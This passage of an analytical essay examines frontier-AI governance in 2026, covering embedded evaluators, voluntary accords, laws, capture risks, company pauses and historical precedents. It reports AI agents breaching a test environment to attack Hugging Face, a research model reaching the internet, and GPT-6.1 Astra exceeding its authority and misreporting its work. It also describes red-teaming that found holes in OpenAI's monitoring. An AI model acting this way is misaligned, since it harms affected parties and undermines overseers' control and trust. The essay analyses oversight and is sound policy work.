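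Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had given six METR employees this kind of access. They have company hardware, office space and tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish without prior approval, though Anthropic can make limited redactions of material such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR can also tell the public what kind of material Anthropic removed and whether it agrees, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. Anthropic also has two lower tiers of access. Evaluators in the middle tier can publish without its consent, while those in the lowest, such as the biosafety group SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need permission to publish.

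Reviewers' freedom to publish has some value even when they do not work on site at the company. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. Anthropic had shared non-public material for the review, and METR still found that the company's report did not adequately support its conclusion. Rivals can learn more from a review like that than from a company's assurances, but METR could not require Anthropic to change anything.

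Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators keep permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. In the United States, a bank can't refuse these government inspectors records or send them home, and their agencies can order it to change its practices, but their findings normally stay confidential. METR, by contrast, can publish its findings but can't compel anyone to act.

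Access is not always enough, even when inspectors have legal powers. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. The examiners had found problems, but nobody had made the bank fix them in time. Inspectors can also become too deferential. Carmen Segarra, a New York Fed examiner stationed at Goldman Sachs, secretly recorded colleagues who seemed reluctant to press the bank. The New York Fed, which later dismissed her, rejected her allegations.

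The small number of evaluators is another weakness. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, who welcomes the access but says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with the paperwork. He would judge the arrangement by whether Anthropic adds evaluators as its models become more capable.

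Altman also promised "employee-like access" in September. The four agreements that OpenAI announced on 16 November are narrower:

| Assessor | What it examines | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI selects the staff they can speak to |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) | METR sets its own priorities, but only within that run |
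| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks on site; no public results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that employees help an assessor find blind spots. But if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve the company before they discuss anything of substance, so an engineer who believed OpenAI was hiding a flaw could hardly use that route. OpenAI responded that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen these assessments,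 and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff.

Apollo did win some protections. OpenAI can limit which supporting evidence Apollo publishes, but it agreed not to withhold data just because it is unfavourable, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls these "meta-transparency" rights and treats them as essential. They let readers discount a conclusion that rests on limited evidence, but they don't give readers the missing evidence.

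None of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, as thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. This is the biggest gap, since compliance is the main thing a rival would want to know about. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes work on the company's tests, not on its decisions. Transluce and OpenAI intend to do a second assessment in early 2027, which would come closer to checking compliance because it would look at how test results affect releases.

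### What the present arrangements require

The September White House Accord on Super Intelligence has four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor, and an independent board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting but did not sign.

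CNA (2026) reports that on 3 December the signatories agreed with the White House on a set of deadlines. By 31 December they are to form the internal team, hire the auditor, and announce a process for controls that keep models from accessing systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards in place, and they "will aim" to have held a board committee meeting on compliance. The deadlines help because in January anyone can ask each company who its auditor is. But each company hires its own auditor, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the text sets no common testing method. Two companies could therefore apply very different tests and both comply, and none of the milestones requires them to publish an audit.

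The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. The leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed it, along with ten companies, according to Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026). The companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere and Hugging Face. BetaKit reports that they committed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when things go wrong, but that the American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta have not signed. The French presidency's announcement mentions a public directory of non-sensitive test results but gives no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The British and Japanese prime ministers joined the meeting, but neither country is on the published list of signatories.

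The EU's AI Act has far more force. It requires developers of the largest general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, to test for systemic risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations, require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. The Act covers models that developers put on the European market, so it is less clear whether it applies to research models used only in house.

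In the United States, California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovery. Developers must also describe how they use outside assessors, but the law does not require an audit. New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The fines are small by European standards. A company with $50 billion in annual sales risks up to $1.5 billion in Europe but $1 million per violation in California.

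Developers may bring these regimes closer together on their own. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is a single document meant to satisfy both California's law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. The US government may instead override state AI laws, as a White House proposal would do. The proposal was not yet law when AGORA added it to its database (*White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*, 2026).

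In September, after President Trump met Xi Jinping, the United States also announced a channel with China for AI incidents. The two governments can use it to warn each other, but it does not let either see inside the other's laboratories.

| Arrangement | Whom it binds | To what | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, voluntarily | Internal controls, an auditor and board oversight | An auditor that each company hires, and its own board | No legal penalty |
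| Paris Call | Six states and ten companies, voluntarily | Risk disclosure, independent tests, early warning and shutdown | Outside testers, with no common inspector | No announced sanction |
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models on the European market | Risk assessment, safeguards and incident reports | The European Commission | Fines, restriction or withdrawal of the model |
| California and New York laws | Large frontier developers | Published safety frameworks and incident reports | State officials | Civil penalties |
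| US-China channel | The two governments | Communication about incidents | Neither inspects the other | Diplomatic protest at most |

### Who noticed the Hugging Face attack

The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July 2026, and the company disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI worked out that its own agents had probably carried it out only on 20 July, nine days after the attack began. Similarly, in 1986 a Swedish power station detected fallout from Chernobyl before the Soviet government had admitted to an accident.

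The full account came later still, on 26 August, from an investigation by two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had two days on site at first and six in total. They had so much to read that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, described the agents' work as often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

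Reporting laws would not have sped up the discovery, because a developer can't report what it hasn't noticed. If OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, a 15-day deadline would have run until 4 August. California's rule may not have applied. Under that law, loss of control is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, although a separate clause on models that deceive their developer might have covered the attack.

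On-site evaluators would probably have missed the incident too, at least while it was happening. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. At a minute each, six people working eight hours a day would need about 24 days to read them. Evaluators could have helped more by checking beforehand whether the test environment was sealed. Amodei's version of their job includes such checks, but OpenAI's November agreements do not clearly provide for them. METR had asked to analyse internal incidents, citing Hugging Face as its example, but was given a narrower scope.

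OpenAI's automatic internal monitoring had the best chance of catching the attack on the first day. The Accord's signatories have now promised controls against this kind of access, but the monitors they promised may not work. In a three-week exercise that METR lists, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee attacked OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities.

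A shared alarm would have helped with the remaining delay by letting Hugging Face send the traces of the intrusion to every frontier developer at once, so that each could search its own logs. The Paris Call's early-warning commitment, which Hugging Face and OpenAI have both signed, could become such a system. The US-China channel would have mattered if the agents had broken into a Chinese system, because Beijing might have taken the intrusion for a deliberate American attack.

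### Who decides what the standard means

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a society with rules of conduct but no courts or legislature. He said its members would be unsure what the rules were, unable to change them deliberately, and liable to quarrel endlessly about breaches. His remedy was a second set of rules about which texts count as rules, how to amend them and who settles disputes. A shared standard needs these too, and the parties can agree on them in the same way that they agree on the standard, without a ruler to supply them.

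Without collective standards, each company interprets its own promises. OpenAI presents its November assessments as support for its commitments under the Accord, which requires only an independent auditor or evaluator. Altman had promised employee-like access. The assessments can therefore satisfy the Accord but fall short of his pledge, and OpenAI chose to mention the Accord. Critics could still compare the assessments with the pledge, because "employee-like" has a fairly plain meaning and most employees can message their colleagues.

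A better procedure would let any party, evaluator or affected outsider ask for a ruling on a disputed term. A small panel, including members from outside the companies, would answer within a few weeks and publish its reasons. Later panels would follow the ruling unless they explained why not, so developers in different countries could build up a common interpretation case by case. A company that rejected a ruling could leave, but everyone would know what it had refused to do.

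Courts and officials will also interpret the parts of a standard that overlap with law. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) argues that attorneys general already hold commitments from OpenAI on decisions such as how soon to resume training after an incident. The attorneys general secured these commitments when the company restructured, for reasons that had little to do with any industry standard.

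Amending the standards needs more care than interpreting them, because a company in breach would want to change the rule it broke. A drafter could require public notice of, say, 60 days and bar amendments from affecting disputes already under way. If the Accord's six signatories could amend their standards by a two-thirds vote, four would have to agree. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which are already planning a standards body together, would need only one more vote.

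### How capture would show

The largest developers could come to control a standard without breaking it. Signs of this would include thresholds that are always set just above what their current models can do, and paperwork that a company with thousands of staff can easily handle but a newcomer can't afford. Outsiders could also count how often a developer refuses an evaluator's request, and how many days it takes to fix a problem after an evaluator finds it.

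There are already some warning signs at OpenAI. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued the company, objects that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the assessors investigate and has set different terms for each. OpenAI also reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before Goodfire turned it down, and an assessor that might later belong to the company it assesses has a reason to go easy on it. OpenAI also fired three safety employees, including Tomek Korbak, who had been the technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. According to thezvi, OpenAI's ostensible reason was improper sharing of information during an outside collaboration. Even if the company was right about that, other employees may now hesitate to talk to an assessor.

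METR, however, has publicly rejected one of Anthropic's central safety arguments and helped expose holes in OpenAI's monitoring, so these evaluators still seem independent enough to criticize developers. Outsiders can use their future findings as a rough test of whether that remains true. If a competent evaluator has a 25% chance of finding a serious fault in any one review, the chance of ten clean reviews in a row is under 6%. A developer with ten clean reviews might be unusually careful, but outsiders should first find out who chose the questions the evaluators investigated.

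## Judging whether a shared standard changed what was built

A developer can comply fully with a standard and still build exactly what it would have built without it. Suppose a company promises to test each new model for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and outside evaluators confirm that it ran the tests. If the company had already been running the same tests for two years, the promise didn't change its conduct. Even if it began testing because of the promise, it may never have changed a model in response to the results.

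To show compliance, an assessor needs a rule precise enough that violations can be identified and a record of what the company did. Showing that the rule made a difference is harder, because the assessor has to estimate what the company would have done without it. One way is to compare signatories with similar companies that did not sign. Suppose the share of signatories that hire outside testers rises from 40% to 70% in a year, while the share of other companies rises from 20% to 40%. Of the signatories' 30-point rise, 20 points might have happened anyway, so the standard might account for the other 10. Even that is doubtful, because companies tend to sign standards that require what they already planned to do. Better evidence would be a memo recording that managers wanted to release a model and dropped the plan because of the rule.

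A change in long-run direction takes longest to show. An assessor would have to look at which systems developers built, which they gave up, and which choices people still had years later. If a company releases the same model six months late, the delay may prevent harm without changing the company's long-run direction.

### Promises to the White House

In 2023 the White House persuaded 15 companies to make eight voluntary commitments, and Apple joined them in 2024. The promises included testing models for dangers and protecting model weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy of the model. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and searched for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each company had kept its promises. Two of the researchers scored every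 company independently. They agreed on 76% of the 480 answers, and the whole team discussed the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83% and Apple worst with 13%. On protecting weights the average was only 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. (The paper also gives a figure of 22.9%, but that is too high to fit the scores it reports for individual companies.)

These scores measure what companies disclose. A company that guards its weights well but doesn't disclose it gets no credit, so actual compliance may be higher. Other scores overstate compliance. Fourteen companies got full marks for helping people identify AI-generated sound and images, but many of them make no products that generate either. The eight companies that do averaged 84%.

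The study gives little reason to think the commitments changed much. Every company reported what its models could do, which it would have wanted to advertise anyway. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that signed two months later. Both groups had more than 15 months to act, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already suited the commitments. They recommend that future signatories publish a report after six months, partly so that outsiders can judge whether the commitments changed what the companies did.

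### Safety frameworks after Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks setting thresholds for intolerable risks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Four more companies joined later. By December 2025, 12 of the 20 had published a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The other eight include Mistral AI and all three Chinese signatories. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that two of the eight, IBM and Samsung, had published documents of another kind, but *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts all eight as having broken their promise.

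The Seoul promise probably led some companies to write their documents. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before the summit, so the promise can explain at most nine of the twelve. But several of those nine appeared in the weeks around the agreed deadline, the Paris summit of February 2025, and companies acting purely on their own schedules would be very unlikely to publish so close together.

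Publishing a framework is a weak test, however. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. No company reached 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. A company that copied all its rivals' best practices would score 54%, three times the median.

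Low scores matter here because a vague rule is hard to break. METR found conditions for halting development in eight of the twelve frameworks, but most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for a step as drastic as a pause. Stelling and colleagues assessed only what companies wrote, and acknowledge that a company's practice may differ from its documents in either direction.

Companies can also revise their frameworks. METR's *Published company policies* lists five versions of Anthropic's policy since February 2026, the first of which dropped its pledge to pause. An assessor therefore has to check which version applied on the day of a decision. If a company changes a rule just before having to obey it, the company has complied even though the rule had no effect.

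### Grades for the whole industry

The latest independent index is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). Seven reviewers graded nine companies in six areas, using public information and whatever the companies told them, as NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* explains. On a scale where 4 is an A and 2 is a C, the leading three companies scored slightly higher than they had in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025). The newer figures come from eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026):

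| | Summer 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 |

These rises do not establish steady progress. They are small enough that they could have come from the reviewers using more questions in some areas than they had a year earlier. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause development. A company can gain points for publishing more about its models while giving up the promise that would have constrained it most.

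The area closest to long-run direction is "existential safety", which includes companies' plans for controlling AI as capable as people. The Future of Life Institute gave no company more than a D+ there, and six of the nine failed.

The index has weaknesses. Mistral, which came last, objected that the criteria do not suit companies that let anyone download and modify their models. Mistral, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek did not answer the survey, so their grades may partly reflect the missing answers.

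### Why OpenAI and Anthropic held back in 2026

Conduct under pressure is better evidence than documents, and in 2026 two companies held back several times:

| What the company did | What prompted it | How long it lasted | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic restricted its Mythos model in April | The model was very good at finding software flaws | About two months | Anthropic released a more restricted version in June |
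| OpenAI paused some training in the summer | The Hugging Face attack, and signs that Astra had reached a critical level of hacking ability | Two weeks, and longer for the largest run | Training resumed |
| OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September | A research model reached the internet | 11 days | Training resumed on 1 October without internet access |
| OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September | The model did not reliably stay within its authority | OpenAI never released it | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |
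| Anthropic delayed its next training run in November | No incident, according to Amodei | At least six weeks | Anthropic will decide in January whether to begin |

No shared standard required any of these steps. If OpenAI and its rivals had adopted the coordinated pausing that Alaga and Schuett proposed, other developers with similar models would have had to stop too. Instead, each company acted on its own rules, fears or interests, and the dates help show which mattered most.

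OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the company's summer pause to the attack and the evidence about Astra. Immediately after the attack, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It did not decide until 7 August that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level in its Preparedness Framework, and it then began monitoring every use of Astra with tools. The first stop was therefore a response to the attack, though the framework explains some of the later precautions. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, as it later reported in *Path to Astra*.

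The framework had not been enough by itself. OpenAI wrote that it now needed an approach that went beyond the framework, and admitted in a technical report on the attack that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. But OpenAI also estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it monitors, which suggests that the monitoring is not just for appearances.

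September's pause is easier to explain because it followed a security failure. A research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models until it had strengthened its defences. Training restarted 11 days later, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* reports that the models now practise on stored copies of web pages instead of the live internet. This change is more lasting than the pause because it affects how OpenAI trains each new model, but OpenAI justified it by the present state of alignment research and monitoring, so it may reverse the change when it thinks these have improved.

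The change also shows how easily an assessor could credit the wrong cause. In October, an open letter from 400 scientists asked for frontier models to start out cut off from external networks. An assessor who checked OpenAI against the letter at the end of that month would have found the company largely in compliance. But OpenAI had restarted training offline on 1 October because of its own incident, so the letter can hardly have been the reason.

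The GPT-6.1 Astra case is the best evidence that a standard can stop a release. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) relayed a report that the model had not met safety standards. Veja's *O que levou a OpenAI a abandonar lançamento de novo sistema* reports a milder description from Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said the model fell short in staying within its authority and in telling users what work it had done.

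Self-interest could explain this too, because few customers want an assistant that exceeds its instructions and misreports the results, and OpenAI had just been through two embarrassing incidents. But holding back also lost OpenAI ground to competitors. Before it had a successor ready, Google's newest model passed GPT-6 Astra on a leading index and Anthropic's passed it on some coding tests, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). The best explanation seems to be that OpenAI followed its own release standard, which the incidents had made harder to ignore.

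OpenAI's decision to scrap the earlier release did not change its direction. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later, while raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) adds that Astra is the first model OpenAI has released to the public with a "High" rating for AI self-improvement. If that is right, users may have got a better-behaved model, but OpenAI moved further towards automated AI research.

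Anthropic's restraint is harder to interpret. It restricted Mythos because of what the model could do, which fits a threshold rule, but a company also has an interest in not selling a tool that criminals could use. In June the American government also blocked Anthropic from releasing Mythos to foreigners until the end of the month. If Anthropic postpones its delayed training run again in January because its safeguards aren't ready, while its rivals keep releasing models, sceptics will find it hard to argue that it merely missed its schedule. If it starts training in January, the delay could still be explained by either restraint or a missed schedule.

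### Recombinant DNA

Biologists had learned to join DNA from different species, a technique called recombinant DNA. In July 1974 a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment with it: giving bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and putting DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. Biologists paused this research until the following February, when about 140 people met at Asilomar, California. They agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter safeguards for riskier experiments, but not to do a few experiments. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, turned their recommendations into guidelines in 1976.

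The moratorium clearly made a difference, since some scientists put off experiments they were ready to do. Evidence that the conference changed the direction of research is mixed. The participants wanted bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory, which led the microbiologist Roy Curtiss to develop a safer strain of *E. coli* that needed nutrients it would not find elsewhere. But the dangers turned out to be smaller than many had feared, and the NIH began relaxing its rules within a few years. The absence of an outbreak is therefore weak evidence that the rules prevented one. The participants also set aside biological weapons and the genetic modification of people, so the conference gave no direction on those subjects.

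Waiting seven months was a modest sacrifice for most academic scientists. Laboratories followed the later guidelines because they could lose their NIH grants if they didn't. Frontier AI developers have no common funder. They get their money from customers and many competing investors, and a company that skips a safeguard may attract more of both. Chips are the nearest equivalent, since nearly every developer needs them and few companies can make the best ones. But no agreement makes the supply of chips depend on a developer's safeguards.

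### The ozone layer

By the 1980s scientists had good evidence that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to freeze CFC production and then halve it, and they later agreed to end it. Every member of the United Nations has since joined the treaty, and governments have eliminated about 99% of the chemicals it controls.

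The economist Scott Barrett argued in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that trade restrictions were crucial to the Montreal Protocol. Members could not trade CFCs with countries outside the treaty, so each country that joined made it more expensive for the rest to stay out. Among rival AI developers, the equivalent would be a penalty for racing that grows as more of them hold back. The treaty also gave poorer countries ten more years to comply and, from 1990, money to help them switch from CFCs.

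Some economists doubt how much the Montreal Protocol achieved at first. James Murdoch and Todd Sandler found in 1997 that countries' early cuts in CFCs were consistent with each country acting in its own interest. Self-interest is a less convincing explanation for the complete phase-out that followed, especially in poorer countries that had planned to use more CFCs.

The effect on direction looks very large. In 2009 the atmospheric scientist Paul Newman and his colleagues simulated a world without controls and found that two-thirds of the ozone layer would be gone by 2065. They assumed production would grow by 3% a year, which is probably too pessimistic, since governments would surely have reacted as the damage mounted. But even much slower growth would have done great harm.

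Cheating on the CFC ban was hard to hide because anyone can sample the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising when they should have been falling. They discovered the breach without entering a factory, and later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell again. No comparable outside measurement would reveal that a company had trained a forbidden model.

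Frontier AI also lacks a trade rule like the Montreal Protocol's. The United States restricts the chips that Chinese developers can use, but a Chinese company cannot get more chips by adopting better safeguards, so the restriction gives it no reason to join a standard. Governments could copy the Montreal rule by allowing unrestricted chip sales to developers that accept inspection and blocking sales to the rest. They would also need an equivalent of the substitute chemicals that let manufacturers keep selling refrigerators. A developer could earn money from its existing models during a pause, but investors paying for the next model might not consider that a substitute.

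### Signs that the direction is changing

Ozone can be measured directly, whereas nobody has a single scale for whether AI is heading towards a good future. Observers could instead track whether dangerous options stay closed and good alternatives stay open:

| What to track | An encouraging result | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models whose weights are stolen or public | The number stays at zero | A theft may go unnoticed |
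| Time needed to stop a misbehaving model | It falls as models become more capable | A drill may be easier than a real escape |
| Share of AI research that people direct | People can still understand and refuse what AI proposes | People may approve work they haven't understood |
| Number of independent frontier developers | No company or country gains control of the whole field | More rivals may also make the race more dangerous |
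| Ability of hospitals and ministries to work without AI | Staff can switch it off and carry on | A backup plan may exist only on paper |

Some of these already have a baseline. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm, or they must pause the activity. An evaluator could measure the actual response times and repeat the measurement with each new model.

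Good results on one measure can hide bad results on another. A country could keep every dangerous model secure by letting one company own them all, which would close off alternatives. People also disagree about which results are good. For example, those who hope AI will be a worthy successor to humanity may welcome a fall in the share of research that people direct.

Even if every measure improved, the standard might not be the cause. Safeguards could get better because customers demanded them or because an incident frightened people. Observers would need to compare developers that adopted the standard with those that did not, which would be impossible if every developer adopted it.

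The worst outcomes are also rare, so a period without one is weak evidence that a standard worked. Suppose the chance of an irreversible disaster is 5% each year, and a working standard would cut it to 1%. The chance of ten years without a disaster would then be 90% if the standard worked and 60% if it did nothing. An observer who began with even odds would end the decade only 60% confident that the standard had worked.

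## Comparing a shared standard with a single decision-maker

A standard can fail even if nearly everyone follows it. Suppose each developer able to build a dangerous model has a 99% chance of complying in any one year. With five such developers, the chance that at least one defects is about 5%. With a hundred, it is 63%. The others can tolerate that risk if a defection only means losing some customers, but not if it could kill most people. Some writers therefore conclude that only one body with authority over everyone could steer AI.

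### The vulnerable world

Nick Bostrom gave this argument its best-known form in 2019. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that, at some level of technology, civilisation will almost certainly be devastated unless it leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns, no authority can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary so much that somebody will want to cause destruction. In his "easy nukes" example, anyone could build a nuclear bomb from common materials. If 99.9% of people obeyed a ban on building one, about eight million people would still break it.

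*The vulnerable world hypothesis by Bostrom* reproduces a passage in which Bostrom concludes that full protection requires closing the gaps in both policing and global governance. One remedy won't close both gaps, since a world authority that settled disputes between states might never find a person building a bomb in a garage, and a perfect police force wouldn't stop two states from racing each other.

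Frontier AI currently faces mainly the governance problem, because training needs so many chips that only large organisations can do it, but this may change. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a training run that takes 10,000 chips today would take fewer than 16 in six years.

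*Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* quotes Bostrom as writing that the reason for wanting surveillance and global governance is roughly proportional to the probability that his vulnerable world hypothesis is true. The economist Robin Hanson doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance, according to a summary of Hanson (2018), *Vulnerable world hypothesis*.

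### What counts as a singleton

The extreme form of central control is Bostrom's singleton. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) writes that a singleton can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and effectively controls major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. It could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that enforced a few background rules so discreetly that people hardly noticed it.

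Bostrom's definition of a singleton also covers something close to a shared standard. He imagines a moral code that requires its followers to favour one another. Once enough people follow it and can check on each other, outsiders gain by joining, and the code may spread to everybody. If it directs behaviour closely enough to coordinate the whole world, he counts it as a singleton. The Montreal Protocol's trade rule worked in a similar way for one group of chemicals.

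A strong enough standard could therefore solve the same problems as a world government. But a standard can't examine new evidence and revise its own aims, so it would not meet List and Pettit's conditions for agency. The proposals below all involve bodies that can make decisions.

### A joint project

In an international project, governments would build advanced AI together. Duncan Cass-Beggs, Matthew da Mota and Abhiram Reddy of the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, have set out a design for a joint laboratory, according to a summary by PYMNTS. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* proposes a partnership of "bridge powers", countries that would otherwise depend on the two AI superpowers, and cites the aircraft maker Airbus and the European physics laboratory CERN as precedents. Twelve European states founded CERN by treaty. Each member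 state has one vote on its governing council, which decides most questions by simple majority.

CERN is a weak precedent for steering AI development because it never had to stop anyone else from doing physics. A CERN-style project that builds frontier models alongside OpenAI and DeepSeek would be one more competitor, and it would need a monopoly to become a single decision-maker.

The campaign for a *Global Public Benefit AI Lab* prefers a precedent with a single decision-maker, the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States proposed an international authority to control the dangerous parts of atomic energy. No country could have vetoed the punishment of a violator. The campaign says the plan nearly achieved its goals, but this overstates its success. The Soviet Union rejected it, partly because the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working. Any plan for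 an AI monopoly raises the same question of who gives up their lead first.

### A treaty body that can stop training

Scher and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want a treaty that stops progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. An Executive Council would govern the treaty, with the United States and China as its initial members. Others could join later, but Scher and his colleagues want to keep the council small so that it can change the rules quickly.

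The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, which is a hundredth of California's legal threshold for a frontier model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility. In 2025 that many chips cost about $500,000. The treaty would also ban research into better training methods, because otherwise people could soon train dangerous models within the 16-chip limit. Members would enforce these rules with diplomacy and sanctions at first, and by other means if those failed.

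The proposal has to cover the whole world for the reason Bostrom gives. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A pause by both countries without global enforcement would probably gain a couple of years. They admit that the political will for a treaty does not exist, so they propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding restrictions in stages.

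A treaty also has to work inside each country. *Local detours on a narrow path* warns that Chinese regulators can lack the independence or power to uphold national law consistently, let alone a treaty. But it cites China's civil nuclear industry, where international inspectors work alongside Chinese agencies with fair success.

### A coalition of democracies

In the interview Wiblin (2026), *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, William MacAskill considers a project in which several democracies build superintelligence together. He argues that any one democracy has a reasonable chance of becoming authoritarian, but that several are unlikely to do so together. The members would jointly write the document that governs the AI's conduct, so the AI would be less likely to serve a single head of state. He mainly compares this project with a purely American one, and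 does not present it as the ideal path.

The coalition's protection against authoritarian control depends on its voting rule. Suppose it has five members, each with an independent 10% chance of becoming authoritarian. If each has one vote, the chance that authoritarian governments gain a majority is under 1%. If the United States holds 52% of the votes because it supplies most of the chips, the chance is 10%, the same as if it had acted alone. The risks may also not be independent, since democracies can fail together, as several European ones did between the world wars.

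The coalition would not include China, so at first it would decide only for its members. It could settle the direction of AI for everyone only by winning the race or by persuading China to stop.

### Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a scenario which is a recommendation rather than a forecast. Axios' *First look* (2026) described it as a prescription for slowing everything down. In the scenario, governments use the plan to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

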